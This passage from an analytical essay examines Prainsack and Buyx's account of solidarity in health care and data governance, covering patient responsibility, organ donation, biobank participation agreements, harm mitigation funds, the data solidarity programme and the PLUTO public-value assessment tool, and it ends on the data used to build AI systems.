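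This argument defends having uniform rules better than it defends the rule that Condliff faced. His disability was strong evidence of need, the standard Prainsack and Buyx recommend. Under a uniform threshold of 35, he would have met the weight requirement without an exception. Prainsack and Buyx suggest that charities could set up hardship funds for exceptional cases, but this would leave some of the patients in greatest difficulty relying on charity, which they distinguish from solidarity.

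### Whether patients owe something in return

Davies and Savulescu (2019), in *Solidarity and Responsibility in Health Care*, argue that solidarity creates obligations for people who receive help as well as for those who give it. They return to Prainsack and Buyx's example of the stranded passenger who lends her phone to her neighbour. They suggest she assumes that he would do something similar for someone who needed help as he does now. If she had just seen him refuse another passenger some change for a drink, she might be less willing to help. In a health service, this means that patients should not impose unreasonable costs on everyone else.

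They test the idea on three patients:

- **Inactivity:** A 58-year-old man has a heart attack, caused partly by moderate obesity. Five years earlier his doctor warned him that inactivity was a serious risk and offered help with exercise, which he turned down.
- **Smoking:** A 45-year-old woman who smokes twenty cigarettes a day develops chronic lung disease. Her doctor had warned her but gave her no support, and she has found it difficult to quit.
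- **Seatbelt:** A 28-year-old man who has driven safely for ten years is hurt in a crash after forgetting his seatbelt because he was late.

Davies and Savulescu would hold patients responsible only if they had refused a "Golden Opportunity", an offer of considerable support to make a specific change that is likely to improve their health, in circumstances that make the change realistic. A single parent with two jobs, for example, can't be expected to cook fresh food every evening. The smoker had no such offer, and the driver made a hasty mistake. Only the inactive man comes close to meeting the condition, and even he would need to have known in advance that refusing could bring a penalty. A patient who makes a sincere effort to change has met the obligation, even if the effort fails.

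This condition lets Davies and Savulescu answer the charge of arbitrariness. Everyone takes risks with their health, but not everyone refuses a clear and well-supported chance to reduce them. Some unhealthy choices are also reasonable, such as working long hours to feed one's children. Davies and Savulescu cite a 2008 article in which Buyx herself argued that solidarity does not rule out every use of personal responsibility in healthcare.

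O'Neill objects that obligations of this kind would fall mainly on the least healthy, who need care most, and that punishing patients who fail to conform could undermine their autonomy. Davies and Savulescu anticipate part of this objection. They reject complete denial of care and prefer taxes on risky products, income-adjusted payments or lower priority on the waiting list. They add that a society may enforce solidarity among patients only if it also enforces it among the wealthy, for instance by penalising tax avoidance and pollution.

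O'Neill's worry still applies to some of these penalties. Davies and Savulescu acknowledge that if two people smoke equally, only the one with an inherited tendency to cancer may become ill and face a penalty. They propose health plans for the whole population to spread the obligation more widely, but a lower place on a waiting list still affects only people who need treatment. Few existing societies could claim to meet their condition about the wealthy, either. Their argument therefore shows that penalties could be compatible with solidarity, but gives little support for introducing them now.

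### Organ donation

The 2017 book examines one proposal for increasing organ donation at each tier. The first, as Dove reports, concerns donation by living people to strangers. British regulators call this "altruistic" donation, a label Prainsack and Buyx reject because it implies that the donor acts purely for someone else. They think it may discourage people who would give out of solidarity, and they want policymakers to promote such donations as acts of solidarity too. The proposal is plausible, but its value depends on whether a change of wording would bring in more donors, which experiments would need to test. The proposal also assumes that the donor recognises some similarity with an unknown patient, such as the possibility of needing an organ herself.

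At the second tier, registered donors would form a club whose members had priority if they needed an organ. By Prainsack and Buyx's definition, the club would count as solidarity only if its members joined mainly to help each other. The promise of priority gives them a selfish reason to join, which makes the arrangement look more like reciprocity. It would also disadvantage seriously ill people who had not registered, which is hard to reconcile with Prainsack and Buyx's wish, in the same book, for public healthcare to exclude as few people as possible.

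The third proposal is to replace opt-in donation after death with an opt-out system, in which the law treats people as donors unless they refuse. Someone who has never thought about donation has not made an "enacted commitment" by failing to object, so a government can't infer solidarity from that under the definition. The law could still express solidarity if citizens supported it as a way of helping one another, much as they might support a tax-funded health service. To show this, a government would need evidence of public support as well as a low number of refusals.

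### Personalised medicine and nudges

Prainsack and Buyx argue in the 2017 book that personalised medicine, which adapts care to the individual patient, can bring personal and collective interests closer together, even though it might seem to emphasise people's differences over their similarities. They want doctors to give more weight to what matters to each patient, and patients to have more support if they choose to donate data to research. They also call for public healthcare systems that exclude as few people as possible. Their case depends on this last condition, because the same information that helps a doctor choose a treatment could help an insurer sort patients by risk.

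The book also discusses nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forbidding the alternatives, as when a hospital canteen puts fruit at the front of the counter. Dove reports that Prainsack and Buyx consider nudges compatible with solidarity if they target the general population and don't stigmatise particular groups. This follows from their view of lifestyle disease, since a canteen that nudges everyone doesn't single out obese people. But a nudge may improve a customer's health without being an example of solidarity, because a customer who takes the fruit only because it is nearest hasn't accepted a burden to help anyone.

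## From biobanks to data and AI governance

Prainsack and Buyx first applied solidarity to data in their 2011 report, where they proposed new rules for research biobanks. A biobank stores samples such as blood or DNA together with information about the donors' health. Over the next decade Prainsack extended these rules to health databases and then to the use of data in general, at first with Buyx and later mainly with other colleagues.

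### The participation agreement

Under a strict rule of informed consent, a donor must know what research her sample will be used for. Large biobanks can't easily follow this rule, because researchers often search the data for patterns without a hypothesis and can't say in advance which diseases they will study. If the research question changes, the biobank has to contact every donor again. Prainsack and Buyx thought the money this costs would be better spent on research, since the risks to donors were usually small. The main danger was that someone might identify a donor without permission and that an insurer or employer might then discriminate against her, which they believed was extremely rare.

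Prainsack and Buyx proposed replacing specific consent with a participation agreement based on veracity, meaning that the biobank tells donors as much as it knows and admits that it can't know everything. The biobank would describe its aims, funding, governance and commercial arrangements, and list the risks and benefits it could foresee. It would also warn donors that the list might be incomplete and that researchers might use the samples for purposes nobody had yet thought of. Before signing, the donor would consider what could go wrong in her own circumstances, including the worst case. An ethics committee would still approve new studies wherever the law required it.

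The biobank would tell donors about their individual results only if a finding was likely to matter greatly for their health, though donors could look up published data online. It would have to prioritise research on pressing health needs over the research expected to be most profitable, and a board with real decision-making power would enforce this. Prainsack and Buyx therefore expected the model to suit publicly funded biobanks best.

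They regard signing the agreement as an act of solidarity, in which a donor accepts some uncertainty to help people who, like her, need medical treatment from time to time. They cite two pieces of evidence that donors would accept such terms. In an American study of almost 800 people, many wanted an informed choice at the start but were willing to give up later choices. When TwinsUK, a research project at King's College London, asked 6,000 volunteers to agree to a new use of their DNA data, only 1% did not consent. Neither result shows why people agreed, and some may have done so out of altruism or indifference. Under a participation agreement, researchers could also have used the data of the 1%, about 60 people, who did not consent.

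Critics of broad consent object that people can't give informed consent to research they know nothing about. Prainsack and Buyx answer that people accept uncertainty in almost every part of life. This reply is fair when the concern is a small risk of discrimination. It is weaker when a donor objects to the research itself, because she can't know from a general warning about unforeseen studies whether she will find one of them offensive.

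Since the agreement leaves more to chance, Prainsack and Buyx wanted biobanks to spend less on preventing small risks and more on helping donors who are harmed. Each biobank would have a committee that could make binding decisions, for example to compensate a donor after an insurer discriminated against her. The biobank would set aside part of its funding for this purpose, and its funder would underwrite the arrangement.

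### Harm mitigation funds

In their 2016 article and 2017 book, Prainsack and Buyx extended the model from biobanks to health databases. They argued that special protection for "sensitive" data no longer worked, because almost any dataset can identify people when linked with enough others. Ordinary facts can also be used against people. If an analyst finds that people in a certain postcode tend to overuse emergency rooms, a company may mark a resident as an expensive patient even if she has never visited an emergency room or given anyone her data.

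Harm mitigation funds were meant to help people in her position. Anyone who believed that a use of data had harmed her, whether the data were her own or other people's, could appeal to a fund without having to show that anyone had broken a law. People independent of the organisation using the data would decide the appeal, and published rules would cover their qualifications, terms of office and conflicts of interest. These decision-makers would consider the type of harm, its severity and its probable cause, using a fixed set of questions to guide their decision without determining it.

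A successful appeal might lead to compensation or a public apology, and the fund would also tell data users and regulators how to avoid similar harm. The money would come from taxes or from a small part of a project's or institution's budget. Claimants would keep all their existing legal rights. As far as Prainsack and Buyx knew in 2016, nobody had set up such a fund.

Including people who gave no data changes the justification. A biobank donor accepts a risk to help others, so it seems wrong to leave her to bear the consequences alone. The woman with the unlucky postcode accepted no such risk. Helping her could still be solidarity if the people who support the fund recognise that data use might harm them too, much as healthy taxpayers share the risk of illness with patients. Another good reason to help her is one of justice, since other people gained from a practice that harmed her.

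### The three pillars of data solidarity

Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues turned these ideas into a general programme in the white paper *Data Solidarity* (December 2022). Prainsack wrote it with four colleagues from Vienna and Poznań, without Buyx. They argue that giving individuals more control over their data is necessary but insufficient. People who have to consent several times a day stop paying attention, and someone who refuses can still be harmed by what companies infer about her from other people's data.

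The programme has three "pillars": making valuable uses of data easier, preventing harm and supporting people who suffer it, and returning some commercial profits to the public. Which measures apply depends on how someone uses the data, not on its type. A hospital can reuse anonymised urine samples for disease research at little risk to anyone, although the samples are medical. Measurements of toxins in the environment don't come from people, but insurers could use them to discriminate against everyone who lives nearby.

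Prainsack and colleagues say that a use has public value if it is likely to bring clear benefits to many people, to society as a whole or to future generations, and unlikely to cause anyone significant and undue harm. Benefits to disadvantaged groups typically count for more. They sort uses into four types:

| Type | Public benefit | Risk | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Acceptable | A public health body studies supermarket sales to improve school meals | Support it with public money or lighter rules |
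| B | Low | Low | A clothing company tailors advertisements to customers' purchases | Return part of any profits to the public |
| C | High | Too high | A charity studies former members of organised crime to learn how to make reporting financial crime easier | Allow it only if the user can reduce the risk |
| D | Low | Too high | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active | Ban it, with heavy fines |

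Prainsack and colleagues write that a type C use becomes type B once the user has reduced its risk. By their definitions, it would become type A, because its benefits are still high. The slip matters because they want to support type A uses and tax type B ones.

Findata, a Finnish public authority, is a partial model for making valuable uses of data easier. It gathers health and social data from different institutions so that researchers can apply for access in one place. Prainsack and colleagues criticise it for treating commercial and non-profit applicants alike, and for charging fees of €250 to €3,000, which may deter those with little money.

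Prainsack and colleagues adopt a later version of the harm mitigation fund, one that Prainsack and Buyx developed in 2020 with the legal scholar Aisling McMahon. National "harm mitigation bodies" would collect a share of companies' profits and of non-profits' funding, and could pay people who had lost money and could get no support elsewhere. A patient advocacy office in Vienna already works in a similar way, and can pay a patient up to €100,000 when it can't reach a settlement or prove malpractice. But it has struggled to get files from powerful institutions, so Prainsack and colleagues want the law to oblige everyone to cooperate. They would also allow multinational companies to set up their own harm mitigation bodies. This is hard to reconcile with the independence that Prainsack and Buyx required in 2016, because a company can easily influence a body that it creates and pays for.

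### The contrast with data altruism

The European Union's Data Governance Act promotes "data altruism", in which people or companies volunteer data for purposes of general interest, such as research, without seeking a reward. Data altruism is mainly a way of obtaining data, whereas data solidarity also covers what happens to the profits and who helps people when something goes wrong. Data solidarity can also mean withholding data, for instance from a powerful corporation.

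Prainsack, in *What is Data Solidarity*, also objects that data altruism divides uses into those that are in the public interest and those that are not. She expects that large companies will "prove" that everything they do benefits the public, while small businesses and charities often can't afford to make that case. Weighing benefits against risks, and letting the public examine the result, should make it harder for large companies to do this.

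Two of the other contrasts are overstated. Prainsack says that people who volunteer data under data altruism give up their rights, but she and her colleagues had described a planned European form for giving and withdrawing consent. The white paper also presents solidarity as mutual and altruism as one-way, but Prainsack and Buyx's definition of solidarity allows one-way help, as in the example of the stranded passenger's phone.

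### Is a data tax solidarity?

Returning profits to the public is the hardest part of the programme to derive from solidarity. Prainsack and colleagues suggest taxing large companies, but not individuals or smaller firms, on type B uses and spending the revenue on harm mitigation bodies or wider digital access. Governments could also require benefit-sharing agreements, like those under which mining companies build roads or schools for nearby communities. Under such an agreement, a data company might have to tell people which of their online activities lower their credit scores. Prainsack and colleagues reject paying individuals for their data, because poorer people would then give up their privacy to get services that richer people could buy with money.

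A company that pays a data tax is not practising solidarity under the revised definition, because it has made no commitment to help anyone and need not recognise any similarity with the people who benefit. Some people pay for a public health service reluctantly, so one could argue that solidarity written into law doesn't depend on each payer's motives. Even then, a data tax differs from a health service, because it takes money from companies to benefit other people, while taxpayers are also potential patients and maintain the service for one another.

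Prainsack and colleagues defend the tax mainly on grounds of fairness. They argue that companies should give something back because they profit from public investment in education and infrastructure, and from data about citizens who bear the risks. Companies also gain an advantage when customers provide data in exchange for a service, because governments don't tax that exchange as they would a sale. The argument about giving something back is closer to reciprocity than to solidarity. It also applies to companies that make large profits from type A uses, since they rely on the same public investment. Prainsack and colleagues could reply that these companies already give something back through the benefits they create, but that reply is still about fair shares.

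The tax therefore rests on justice, although citizens could show solidarity by spending the revenue on people harmed by data use. Its basis in justice isn't an objection to the tax, and Prainsack and colleagues say that solidarity can't replace justice. They cite a 2022 paper by Matthias Braun and Patrik Hummel, who argue that justice in data use depends on solidarity, because someone has to listen to marginalised people and treat their concerns as shared problems before an injustice can be put right. On this view, solidarity helps people notice and act on injustice, but they still need a standard of justice to decide what companies owe.

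### Two uses in PLUTO

Prainsack and her colleagues at the University of Vienna built PLUTO, the Public Value Assessment Tool, to help people decide which type a use of data belongs to. The tool is a free online questionnaire launched in October 2023. Its 25 questions, described in *Data solidarity* (El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack, 2025), cover who is using the data, who benefits, who bears the risks and what safeguards exist.

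Each answer can change the score for benefit or for risk. One question is whether the data user has a procedure for answering public requests for information. A "yes" adds two points on the risk scale, a "no" subtracts two, and "I don't know" isn't counted. Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) explain in *PLUTO* that the tool converts both totals to a scale from −1 to 1 and uses them to place the result in one of the four types. It also shows users what would improve their score.

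In 2016 Prainsack and Buyx gave analysing clinical records to find out what patients who recover quickly from an operation have in common as an example of data use in the public interest. Their example of a use that was not in the public interest was targeted marketing. PLUTO requires more information about both uses, so one can only estimate where it would place them.

Suppose a public hospital carries out the recovery study. The study's purpose is research and it would benefit future patients, so it should score well, especially if those patients include marginalised groups or people in poorer countries. The main risk is that someone identifies patients from their records. The hospital can improve the study's score by assessing this risk beforehand, watching for harm and offering an accessible complaints procedure. With these safeguards the study would probably be type A, but without them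 it might be type C.

A large retailer that targets advertisements would start at a disadvantage, because PLUTO's standards are higher for big, well-funded organisations. It would also score low on benefits, since most of the gain goes to the company. If it only matches clothes to customers' tastes, the result would probably be type B. If an advertiser uses similar methods to keep certain groups from seeing offers of jobs or loans, the risk is much greater and the use could be type D. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that PLUTO might misclassify a useful case, such as personalised advertising that leads people to buy more sustainable products.

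PLUTO therefore assesses data uses more carefully than Prainsack and Buyx did in 2016, when they sorted them by purpose. But two organisations running the same analysis can get different results, which depend on weights the developers chose. El-Sayed and colleagues tested the tool on real cases and adjusted the weights so that the scores agreed with qualitative assessments. This agreement can't show that the assessments are right. In early trials, results also leaned towards type C even when testers deliberately gave answers that should have produced a different type. The developers corrected this by rescaling the scores.

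Koesten and colleagues later asked 12 non-specialists to use PLUTO to assess a fictional company that offered AI diagnoses, which the researchers had designed as a type D case. The participants found PLUTO easy to use, rating it an average of 91.67 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, although several at first thought "benefit" meant the company's profit. One participant said that the tool "basically does the ethical judgment", but its developers, El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues (2023), warn on the *PLUTO* website that a score should not be the sole basis for any decision. Because the study used only one invented case, it provides little evidence about whether people would classify real cases correctly.

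PLUTO also relies on honest answers. Koesten and colleagues saw no need to stop users from manipulating their scores, because the scores have no consequences. But El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that regulators could refuse licences for uses with negative public value. Companies would then have a strong reason to give flattering answers. Koesten and colleagues accept that regulators would need to audit the answers, but leave the question of how best to do so to future work.

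### The implementation guide and uptake

Connor Hogan, Prainsack and two colleagues wrote DTH-Lab's *Putting data solidarity into practice* (2025), a guide to applying these ideas. DTH-Lab, the Digital Transformations for Health Lab in Geneva, produced it with the University of Vienna. Prainsack helped launch it on 3 October 2025 at the European Health Forum Gastein, a health policy conference in Austria. According to the University of Vienna's *New publication* (2025), the guide offers separate strategies for local policymakers, national governments, businesses and civil society organisations. It covers PLUTO, harm mitigation bodies and benefit-sharing agreements.

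So far there is more evidence of interest in PLUTO than of its adoption. Koesten and colleagues say they are working with organisations that want to implement it, including a non-profit in Kenya and European public health bodies. Poland's data protection office has published slides by the Data Solidarity Project. This publicises the tool but doesn't commit the office to using it. The slides simplify the four types of data use into three zones, "facilitate", "mitigate / share" and "prohibit", but the middle zone combines uses whose profits should be shared and uses that must first be made safer.

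In a 2025 interview with ICT&health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?*, Prainsack argues that the European Health Data Space, an EU framework for sharing health data, is a missed opportunity to treat such data as a public good. In her view, this lets large technology companies go on profiting from the data with little return to the public.

### Data behind AI systems

Data solidarity applies to AI mainly through the data developers use to build it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that developers often train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text copied from the internet. They add that the benefits go mainly to English speakers in Britain and the United States and to people in richer countries. They also discuss criticism that public bodies were not transparent enough, and ignored public value, when they shared health data with companies that build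 diagnostic models.

Prainsack and colleagues give an example from 2016, when the AI company DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, announced a partnership with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. They planned an app to help doctors manage acute kidney injury, and DeepMind received millions of patient records solely for this purpose. Critics worried that DeepMind might train other models on the records, or that its parent company might link them with other Google products. Prainsack and colleagues say that judging whether the project had public value would require a more detailed assessment.

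The example also shows a difficulty in using PLUTO for AI. The tool assesses one specific use of data, but a developer can train several models on the same records and sell them for different purposes. An app for kidney patients might be type A, while another model trained on the same records might be type D. Regulators would need a new assessment each time the purpose changed, and would have to rely on the developer to tell them. If the developer did not, harm mitigation bodies could help, because a person misjudged by a predictive system could appeal without proving which company or dataset was responsible.
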